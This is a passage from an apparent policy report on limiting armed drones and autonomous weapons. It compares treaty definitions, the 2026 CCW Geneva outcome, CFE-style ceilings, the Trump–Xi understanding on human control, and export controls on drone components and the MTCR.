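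The CCW text does this to some extent. A weapon counts as autonomous if people have set only the category of target, but not if they have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If an officer picked out a column of ten tanks and let the weapon choose which one to hit, the weapon would apparently fall outside the definition. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets" instead, which would have required a person to choose each tank.

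The reach of the CCW text also depends on what counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated", while the final version says only that they operate together. Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires. Sensors that are not weapons might then need the legal review that states give new weapons. The chair, however, thought the two versions meant the same thing.

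The definition does not cover software that only recommends targets. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover the decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An army could exploit this by having a person approve each recommendation with one click. The weapon would then not count as autonomous, even if the person had no time to check the recommendations.

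### Target lock-on

Terminal guidance is the hardest case, because a person chooses the target but software completes the attack. The pilot of an FPV drone flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then compares each camera image with the last one and steers towards the vehicle. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. All three definitions exclude terminal guidance as long as the software only follows the vehicle that the pilot marked.

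Tracking can fail, however. Smoke or trees may hide the vehicle for a moment, and the software then has to find it again in a new image. If it locks on to a different truck, the machine has in effect selected the target, although nobody meant it to. A longer flight leaves more time for such errors. A pilot who marks a vehicle from 5 kilometres away hands over control for more than three minutes, during which the crew could surrender or an ambulance could pull up alongside.

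Ireland raised this problem in the debate of 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It called the exclusion for targets chosen by people a "loophole", since the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. A treaty could go further and treat a target as chosen by a person only if the weapon strikes within, say, 30 seconds of lock-on. The limit would be arbitrary, and a faster drone could travel farther within it, but investigators might be able to check compliance from recorded video.

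The definition excludes lock-on because it would otherwise cover the Javelin anti-tank missile and other "fire-and-forget" missiles that armies have used for decades. A Javelin gunner locks on to a target before firing, and the missile then guides itself. But the exclusion also exempts FPV drones with lock-on, whose cameras and processors may need only different software to search for targets without a pilot.

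### A change of software setting

A drone could have two settings. In the first, it attacks only an object that the pilot has marked. In the second, it searches an area and attacks the first object that its software classifies as a tank. Both settings use the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, and may use the same image-recognition program. Switching from the first setting to the second turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without adding weight, reducing range or raising the price.

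The definitions seem to give different results for this drone. The Red Cross wording covers weapons that select targets, so it arguably excludes the drone while the second setting is off. The American definition covers a weapon that "can" select targets, but the semi-autonomous category depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and its owner can simply declare that intention. The drone probably counts under the CCW text even if nobody uses the second setting, because it is capable of selecting a target.

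A capability test has to specify which code counts. If it counts code that is installed but switched off, an army can delete the code before an inspection and reload it afterwards. If it also counts code that somebody could install, almost any drone with a camera and a good enough processor qualifies, including many civilian drones. Alwardt notes that outsiders cannot judge a drone's software from its exterior, and that governments want their weapons to remain "black boxes" to inspectors.

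Even after an attack, observers may not be able to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2020, forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter 0.78 metres across, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 can attack autonomously, but Altmann and Suter say it is not fully clear whether it did so there or people steered it.

Alwardt suggests judging the weapon's technical capabilities in combination with the purpose of the operation, the surroundings and the degree of human control. An unsupervised drone with simple sensors would be an obvious problem if it hunted fighters in a city, but it might be acceptable against warships at sea. This approach avoids much of the trouble with settings, but an inspector could not use it to determine whether a drone in a warehouse is legal.

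### Five systems compared

The table applies the definitions to five systems: a hobby quadcopter whose pilot drops a grenade, an FPV drone with lock-on, a Shahed-type drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch, the Harpy, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980. In automatic mode, the Phalanx detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft without an operator's input. The thresholds for weight, payload and price are examples, and the entries on autonomy are interpretations of the texts, since no official body has ruled on these cases.

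| Definition | Quadcopter with grenade | FPV drone with lock-on | Shahed-type drone | Harpy | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft up to 2 m | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aircraft under 15 kg | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Range of 25 km or more | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payload of 5 kg or more | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Price under $10,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
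| Coordinated swarm | No | Not usually | Not usually | No | No |
| Attacks only equipment | No | No | No | Yes, though crews may die | Yes, though crews may die |
| Autonomous (US) | No | No, if the pilot picks the target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous (Red Cross) | No | No, if the pilot picks the target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous (CCW, 2026) | No | No, if the pilot picks the target; an unused search setting may count | No | Yes, if it can kill a radar crew | Yes, if it can hit crewed aircraft |

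No row in the table clearly covers both the FPV drone and the Shahed-type drone, the two weapons that Russia and Ukraine build in the largest numbers. A negotiator who wants to limit both needs two definitions, or one as broad as "armed uncrewed aircraft".

The three definitions of autonomy differ only on the unused search setting. All three cover the Phalanx, which protects a ship's crew from missiles, and exclude a drone that flies into a power station at coordinates chosen by a person. This is because the definitions are meant to keep people in charge of choosing targets. They are of little use to a government worried mainly about the number of drones crossing its border.

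### Narrow or broad

A narrow definition typically joins several features with "and". For example, a treaty might ban uncrewed aircraft that are larger than 2 metres, fly more than 25 kilometres and choose their own targets. Of the five systems, only the Harpy would qualify. A builder would need to change only one feature to escape the ban, and would choose the easiest. Shrinking a Shahed-sized drone to 2 metres halves its payload, but adding a person who clicks to approve each target is a minor change, so the size limit would not strengthen the ban. Joining the features with "or" would force the builder to change all of them, but the ban would then cover every large or long-range drone, including civilian ones.

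Broad definitions provoke opposition from those who make or own the systems covered. A ban on every drone that can carry a grenade would include those that farmers, surveyors and film crews use, so their manufacturers would fight it. A ban on every weapon that can select its own targets would include the Phalanx air-defence gun, which the United States and more than 20 other countries operate. Altmann has proposed banning autonomous weapons with an exception for existing short-range defences that have an automatic mode. Drafters would have to define the exception, perhaps by requiring that the weapon stay on a ship or base and fire only at incoming missiles and aircraft. The cluster munitions ban shows that a tightly worded technical exception can work.

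Campaigners prefer to start with a broad definition. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged governments to keep the definition wide so that an agreement could address the dangers of growing autonomy, and Ireland's delegate called it futile to seek a watertight one before negotiations began. A broad definition makes sense if negotiators can add exceptions later, but governments that expect a ban will try to narrow it from the start.

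How broad a definition states will accept depends partly on what rules apply to the weapons it covers. The American directive can cover the Phalanx because it regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. It requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use, and it exempts some supervised defences of ships and bases from that review. If a treaty banned every weapon that fits the same definition, the US Navy would have to give up the Phalanx, which it has relied on for more than 40 years.

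## Choosing a limit for armed drones and autonomous weapons

Negotiators who have agreed on a definition can attach anything to it, from a complete ban to a duty to report. Altmann and Suter rank five options by how much they cover, and advise governments to fall back on the next one whenever they cannot agree on the one above:

1. A ban on weapons of any size that attack autonomously without meaningful human control.
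2. A ban on swarms of autonomous armed systems.
3. Limits on armed swarms, for example on the number of drones and on their size, range and weapons.
4. Minimum sizes, such as 2 metres for armed drones and a diameter of 69 millimetres for missiles, with anything smaller prohibited.
5. Ceilings on the number of small armed drones and missiles, modelled on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) but applied worldwide.

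Altmann and Suter published this ranking in March 2023, when the fourth option would have meant withdrawing several existing drone models. Russia and Ukraine would now have to give up millions of FPV drones to comply. Most armies do not yet depend on weapons that choose their own targets, so the first option may have become easier to accept than the fourth, even though Altmann and Suter ranked it as more ambitious.

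### Banning autonomous attack

Most armies would give up little if they soon accepted a ban on all autonomous attacks. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but that no army has introduced them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A ban would also reduce the danger of accidental escalation, which Altmann and Suter fear could happen if two rivals' autonomous weapons reacted to each other's errors. It would restrict swarms of every size too, since most need autonomy to work.

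But an army could abandon the ban within days of a war starting. Suppose two rivals each own 500,000 drones with cameras and processors, and one has secretly developed software that finds targets. That rival could load the software onto all its drones while the other was still writing its own. Even an honest government would therefore want the software ready. Arms control treaties rarely restrict research, because checking laboratories and computers would be intrusive.

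Governments also disagree about what human control requires. In March 2026, the draft under discussion in the CCW called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. When the expert group finished its report in September, Türkiye stated for the record that such phrases set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. A ban might change very little if each government could decide how much control was enough.

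### Banning autonomous attacks on people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would have to limit the area, duration and scale of each attack, keep it away from civilians, and ensure that a person can intervene.

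This proposal reflects the greater difficulty of judging whether a person is a lawful target. A tank is a military target almost anywhere, but soldiers may not be attacked when they are wounded or surrendering, and software would have to recognise this from a few seconds of video. Altmann and Suter expect small drones to make this mistake more often than larger weapons because they carry fewer sensors and less computing power.

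But a defender like Ukraine needs to stop infantry most of all. If Firsov is right that Russian assault groups have shrunk to two to four soldiers, a drone that may attack only vehicles when operating autonomously would often find nothing to attack. Russian assault troops also ride motorcycles, and treaty negotiators would have to decide whether a drone that recognises a motorcycle is targeting the machine or its rider.

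### Limiting swarms and very small weapons

The argument for restricting swarms is based on the damage that hundreds of coordinated drones could do at once. Altmann and Suter are particularly concerned about attacks on nuclear forces. A larger aircraft could carry small drones most of the way to a missile base or radar, and a government that feared such an attack might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early. Altmann and Suter want states, at a minimum, to rule out autonomous swarms large enough to cause mass casualties.

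If states will not ban swarms, Altmann and Suter suggest scoring them by the number and power of their drones. The simplest score would multiply the number of drones by the weight of explosive each one carries. Fifty drones carrying half a kilogram each would score 25, as would five carrying 5 kilograms each. But the two swarms would suit different targets, so a single score cannot rank them for every purpose.

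Defenders may also need swarms. At the reported peak of 5,500 Gerans a month, Russia could send about 180 a day. A country under such an attack would want interceptor drones that divide the incoming aircraft among themselves. Negotiators could exempt swarms that attack only other aircraft, but some interceptors could also hit ground targets such as trucks.

A minimum size would mainly keep weapons away from terrorists and assassins. Armed groups could not easily build a reliable insect-sized weapon, but they might steal or buy one that a state had developed. If the 2-metre and 69-millimetre limits are unacceptable, Altmann and Suter would settle for 0.2 metres and 40 millimetres, or even 0.1 metres and 20 millimetres. The last pair would rule out insect-sized drones and pencil-sized missiles but would not significantly limit what armed groups can do. A minimum size that armies would accept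 today would therefore still allow nearly all the drones used in Ukraine.

### How the conventional forces treaty counted weapons

The CFE treaty of 1990 is the most detailed precedent for a numerical ceiling. It set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and capped the share that any one country could hold.

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for one country |
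|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The purpose was to make a surprise attack across Europe harder. Each group could keep only 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to put the rest in declared storage sites, so that bringing them out would take time and attract attention.

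The parties agreed on a list of existing models in each category. Every year each government reported how many items it had, which units held them and where. Items still in a factory, in use for testing or waiting for export did not count. To remove a tank from its count, a government generally had to destroy or convert it by an approved method, and inspectors were allowed to watch. By the end of 1995 the parties had eliminated more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

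Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It then assigned some army equipment to naval infantry and coastal defence and argued that the ceilings did not cover this equipment. Other governments held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to make equivalent cuts. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped taking part altogether in 2015 and formally left in 2023.

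### Why ceilings work badly for expendable weapons

The CFE treaty counted guns but not shells. A gun lasts for years, so an annual count says a lot about an army's strength. An FPV drone usually flies one attack, which makes it more like a shell, and the number in storage on one day says little about how many an army can use in a year. When stocks are steady, the two are related as follows:

*average stock = number used per year × average storage time in years*

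If an army uses 8 million drones a year and each spends two weeks between the factory and its last flight, the average stock is about 307,000. The army could keep to a ceiling of 310,000 and still launch 8 million a year. If negotiators halved the ceiling, the army could comply by cutting that time to one week.

Inspectors would also struggle to check how many drones a state has, because the stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start plus production minus use, and nobody outside the army can confirm how many drones it fired, lost or broke. A government that made 8 million drones and overstated its losses by 1 per cent of production could hide 80,000. If each one fits in a box of 0.03 cubic metres, about 30 large lorries could carry them all, so a state that had moved them outside the treaty area could bring them back overnight.

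Breakout would be quick even if every party had complied. The CFE treaty allowed a party to leave with 150 days' notice, and in that time a country making 8 million drones a year would produce another 3.3 million. Two countries with equal stocks would also be far from equal if one could replace its drones twice as fast. A ceiling on production would deal with this better than a ceiling on holdings, but inspectors would have to track the output of many small workshops, and some that made civilian drones could switch to military ones after the treaty ended.

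The list of existing models would also go out of date quickly. Updating it every few years, as negotiators could with a list of tanks, would be too slow because a drone workshop can change the frame, radio or warhead from one batch to the next.

Ceilings make more sense for drones that return and fly again. A pilotless jet fighter costing tens of millions of dollars will stay in service for years and need an airfield and a maintenance crew. Altmann and Suter want any successor to the CFE treaty to include armed drones, with separate categories by size and wing type, though they see little prospect of talks on a successor at present. Large one-way attack drones are an intermediate case. Russia makes them at a known factory, but at peak output could refill a permitted stock of 5,000 in 27 days.

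### Exclusion zones

An exclusion zone bans weapons from an area without limiting how many a state owns. Nobody has to count them, because a single armed drone inside the zone is a violation.

In September 2018, North and South Korea agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from their land border in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and one flew close to the centre of Seoul. South Korea sent drones north in reply. The no-fly zones stayed in force until November 2023, when South Korea suspended them after the North launched a spy satellite.

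Distance gives defenders little time to react to drones, because a drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses 15 kilometres in ten minutes. An exclusion zone that wide would keep out most FPV drones whose pilots stay outside it, but Shahed-type drones could still fly over it from hundreds of kilometres away. These zones therefore suit quiet borders and particular sites, such as nuclear power stations, better than a front line.

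### Rules on use

Armies would give up less under a rule on use than under a ceiling. Such a rule could forbid attacks on power stations, or allow a weapon to search for targets only within one square kilometre and for at most ten minutes.

Russia and Ukraine briefly accepted such a rule in March 2025, when each agreed with the United States to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days. Both stood to gain, because Ukrainian drones had been hitting Russian refineries and Russian drones and missiles had been hitting the Ukrainian grid. But no neutral body monitored the pause, and each government accused the other of breaking it. Russia let it lapse in April. Like the submarine rules of the 1930s, such a rule lasts only while both sides expect to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

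### Notification and data exchange

Transparency measures are the least demanding option for armies. Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments in Europe, governments exchange data on their forces and give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Altmann and Suter think virtually all the document's measures, including demonstrations of new weapon types and visits to military exercises, could cover small armed drones. They also propose removing the range threshold from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, so that governments report transfers of short-range drones and missiles.

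Such reports could help rivals distinguish a routine purchase from preparation for war, and they would give governments a baseline count if they later wanted a ceiling. They cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain why its troops were near the border. Russia did not answer and invaded two weeks later.

### The case for leaving cheap weapons unlimited

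Some strategists consider cheap, accurate weapons an advantage that democracies should build on. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Battles of Precise Mass* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that armies once had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Cheap sensors and commercial software now let them have large numbers of accurate weapons, which Horowitz calls "precise mass". He was writing about what armies should buy, but the same reasoning counts against a treaty that would take these weapons away.

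A limit on cheap armed drones matters most to countries that are weaker than their enemies. Ukraine cannot match Russia in tanks, aircraft or soldiers, but it can make a $400 drone that destroys a $10 million vehicle. A ceiling agreed in 2021 would have restricted the drones that later helped Ukraine resist, while leaving Russia's advantages in older weapons untouched. But cheap drones have also helped Russia, which makes FPV drones by the million and sends Geran attack drones against Ukrainian cities, so both countries would have lost something under a limit.

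Supporters of autonomy also see it as a way to overcome jamming. Suppose a $400 drone hits its target 40 per cent of the time when the radio link works and 10 per cent of the time when the enemy jams it. Jamming then raises the cost of each hit from $1,000 to $4,000. Software that finishes the attack without a radio link could eliminate most of that increase, and a ban would restore the advantage to the side with better jammers.

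The United States and Russia add a legal argument. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before they attack. On this view, those rules already prohibit any weapon that cannot be used within them, and other weapons need no special treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news site, Russia argued at the November conference that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier paper calling for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It largely wants each state to impose its own controls, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

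### How supporters of a treaty reply

Most governments at the conference answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Those laws specify what a commander must weigh before an attack, but they set no limit on how long a machine may search for targets after the commander has stopped watching. A treaty could set that limit in advance, whereas existing law is mostly applied after someone has died and an investigator has to work out who made the decision.

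The ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also make a moral argument. In August 2026 they warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously, which they called crossing a "moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Better software would not settle whether they are right. If an autonomous drone killed half as many civilians as one with a human pilot, people who care only about the number of deaths would want armies to use it, but people who think that a person must always make the decision to kill would still object.

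Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, puts more weight on urgency. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said after the conference that armies were already using this technology and that delay put civilians at risk, Løvold reports.

Ukraine's defence is a much stronger argument against ceilings and size limits than against a rule on human control. Such a rule would still allow Ukraine's piloted drones and the two methods that armies already use against jamming, which are fibre-optic cables and software that follows a target the pilot has marked. The main loss would be drones that search for moving targets deep in jammed territory, beyond the reach of a cable or a pilot's camera. That is a real military loss, but far smaller than losing FPV drones.

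### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, would open negotiations in November 2026. The expert group had spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of those elements. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

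States disagreed on how quickly to negotiate. In October a group of 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict mandate. According to Bot Mutiny, the Irish-led plan would have given negotiators 25 days over three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a different proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

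The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block any of these plans. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. By Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in dispute. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

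The majority then gave way in stages during Friday night:

- A "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol".
- The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol.
- The presumption disappeared.
- At about 2 am, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

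Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference finally adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" early on 21 November.

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block the text, or accept it and still prevent it from becoming law.

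Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. The new mandate requires the group to draft the instrument itself, whereas the last one asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But governments have not promised to ban or restrict anything, and drone makers will have had two more years to develop autonomous weapons by the time of the next decision.

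The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued for human control before the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026).

### China's position

China supports a treaty in principle but has set conditions that could postpone it indefinitely. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons. The ministry supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" but did not say who would judge when they were.

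In a paper submitted to the CCW the following month, China (2025) called for early progress in the expert group. It also asked states to balance legitimate military needs against humanitarian concerns and to keep deciding by consensus, which gives China a veto. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

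China's idea of what to ban is also narrow. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable ones have five features: they are lethal, they act without any human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to do things their makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five, a ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, and would exempt even a drone that found and attacked people by itself, as long as someone could switch it off.

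Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the mandate on the last night in Geneva. Russia and the United States were already resisting, so China did not have to reveal how much it would accept.

### Routes outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can negotiate one among themselves, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. They could then vote by majority to ban autonomous attacks on people, without needing Russian or American consent. But the countries building most of these weapons would probably stay out. Supporters would have to hope that the treaty changed outsiders' behaviour, or at least made it harder for them to buy parts and find partners.

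The UN General Assembly offers a second route. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. In December 2024 it passed resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The vote shows wide support for talks, but some of the governments that backed them might not vote for a ban.

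Both routes involve a choice between strong rules and broad agreement, which has divided the CCW for years. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria warned during the talks that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage later efforts for decades, while the United States insisted that states needed both quality and consensus. A treaty limited to willing states could have stricter rules, but fewer of the major militaries would follow them.

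Governments can also sign political declarations, which need no ratification and have no legal force. The United States and China both endorsed a call for the responsible military use of AI in 2023 but declined to join a later declaration on the subject. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays two explanations. Each country worries that the other would break the commitments without anyone being able to prove it, and both consider the declaration too general to deal with problems such as autonomous weapons and battlefield mistakes.

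### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

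The first statement covers every military decision that AI makes, which would include a single drone choosing a single target. The second covers only major actions. Bessent later said that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. He did not say how large an operation must be to count as major, or whether involvement means choosing the targets, approving a plan or being able to stop the attack. Under the loosest reading, a general who ordered an offensive would satisfy the agreement even if 10,000 drones then chose their own targets.

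A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the understanding also has no known means of checking compliance and that neither government has explained how it will work. The understanding is vaguer than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement had no means of verification either, but it concerned one rare decision that both governments could identify.

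Officials could still make the new understanding more specific by agreeing on what counts as a major action and what the person involved has to do. They could do this through the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, or at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two leaders are due to meet again.

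## Controlling exports, parts and commercial drones

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still restrict what their own companies sell, without the buyer's consent. These controls work best on an input that has few makers, no easy replacement and little civilian demand. If there are many makers, a buyer can go to another one. If civilians buy the input by the million, customs officers cannot pick out the few shipments meant for weapons, and a control strict enough to stop those will also stop many civilian shipments.

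### Applying the test to drone parts

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components, according to *Drones*, Tollast's (2025) study for the London defence institute RUSI. China's government alone could therefore restrict most of the supply of several parts, but none of these parts clearly meets all three conditions.

| Part | Few makers? | Hard to replace? | Little civilian demand? |
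|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | No | No | No |
| Motor | No, but China dominates the magnets | Yes, at a low price | No |
| Battery | China dominates | Partly | No |
| Daylight camera | No | No | No |
| Thermal camera | China makes most of the lenses | Partly | Partly |
| Navigation receiver | No | No | No |
| Small AI processor | Partly | Partly | No |

Of the drone parts, motors come closest to having a supply that governments could control. Hobbyists can assemble motors by hand, but the strong magnets inside contain neodymium, a rare earth metal, and China produces around 90 per cent of the world's supply. One expert told Tollast that a buyer could insist on non-Chinese magnets, but "at ten times the cost". Controlling the magnets would be difficult because electric cars and wind turbines use the same kind. If each motor contains 10 grams of magnets, eight million four-motor drones would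 need 320 tonnes, or 16 per cent of the 2,000 tonnes that Europe's small magnet industry expected to make in 2025. To keep that amount from drone makers, officials would have to track magnets through the whole car industry.

Thermal cameras, which let pilots attack at night, are a better target for controls because their lenses often need germanium, and most of those lenses come from China. Ukraine now makes its own thermal camera for FPV drones, with a resolution of 256 by 192 pixels. Experts consider about 640 by 512 to be good quality, so the substitute works but shows less detail.

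Phone makers have made navigation parts small and cheap. Altmann and Suter describe a civilian satellite receiver that weighs 8 grams with its antenna. They also compare prices for motion sensors, which track a drone's position without outside signals. A military-quality sensor costs around $2,000, a commercial one less than $200, and the kind in a phone a few dollars. A government could control military-quality sensors, but a drone that can correct its position by satellite or camera may not need one.

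Small AI processors are harder to judge. Terminal guidance runs best on powerful boards such as those from the American company Nvidia, but some Russian FPV drones use the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese computer. Companies often do not know where their chips come from. Tollast cites a 2024 survey of 200 American manufacturers in which 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

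Even a successful cut-off may have a modest effect on the price of a drone:

*rise in drone price = part's share of the price × (new cost ÷ old cost − 1)*

In Ukraine, a Chinese flight controller (the circuit board that steers the drone) and the board that powers the motors sell for about $70 together. A pair that meets American rules against Chinese parts costs about $180. A $400 drone built with the Chinese pair would cost $510 with the compliant pair, an increase of 27.5 per cent. An army with a fixed budget could then buy about 22 per cent fewer drones.

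### The missile regime's thresholds

The oldest export controls that cover drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987 and now has 35 partner countries. It is meant to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The regime has no legal force, and each partner decides on its own export licences.

Category I, the strictest, covers complete systems that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Partners have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them. The 500-kilogram figure comes from an estimate of how heavy a new nuclear state's first bomb would be. Category II includes drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres but carry less, and partners have much more freedom to approve their export.

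A Shahed-136 has a reported maximum range of 2,000 kilometres, more than six times the threshold. Its warhead weighs 50 to 90 kilograms, according to The Kyiv Independent, far less than the 500 kilograms required for Category I, so the Shahed falls into Category II. But Russia launched more than 32,000 of these drones in 2025, and together they could carry 1,600 to 2,880 tonnes of explosives. The regime's payload limit applies to each aircraft separately, which makes sense for a nuclear bomb but not for a weapon that armies use in thousands.

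Most small drones are in neither category. The Category I thresholds are 15 times the range and 200 times the payload of an FPV drone that carries 2.5 kilograms for 20 kilometres. Of the 152 small drone types in Altmann and Suter's database, only one can fly more than 300 kilometres. The regime also covers drones of any range that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid or powder, but almost none of the small types can carry that much. Partners could lower the thresholds, though Altmann and Suter consider this far-fetched.

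Listing a drone does not guarantee that anyone will stop its export. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, notes that a UN Security Council resolution applied the regime's list to Iran until October 2023. The Shahed's range put it well within those restrictions, but Russia was using it in Ukraine by autumn 2022.

### How the United States loosened the rules

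The United States has reinterpreted its commitments several times to sell more drones. In July 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

On 3 January 2025, President Biden issued a memorandum giving officials more flexibility to export missiles and related technology. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presented this as a way to strengthen allies while preserving non-proliferation. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* counted four ways the memorandum relaxed a 1993 policy and warned that the move might "boomerang".

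On 15 September the Trump administration went further when the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025). Large drones would no longer face a presumption of refusal. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s, which are large, reusable attack drones (Al-Monitor, *US reinterprets arms control pact*, 2025). The United States did not need the other partners' approval for the new reading, and it will find it harder to object if one of them adopts a similar reading for its own exports.

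Supporters of looser rules think the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restrains the wrong countries. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that selling more capable American drones and missiles to chosen partners is "part of the solution". This makes sense if a buyer refused by the United States would get a similar drone from China or Turkey, but it is less convincing for the most advanced systems, which fewer countries can supply.

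In August 2026 the United States also relaxed its controls on drones with civilian and military uses. It raised the flight time at which stricter national-security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours, and dropped a test of how well a drone copes with gusts, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). It tightened controls on exports to some countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes. An FPV drone that flies 24 kilometres at 25 metres a second is in the air for 16 minutes, below even the old limit.

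Wars have probably shaped the drone trade more than these changes. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of military drone exports over the past few years (Udinmwen, 2026, *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*), and each was arming a country already at war.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement covers

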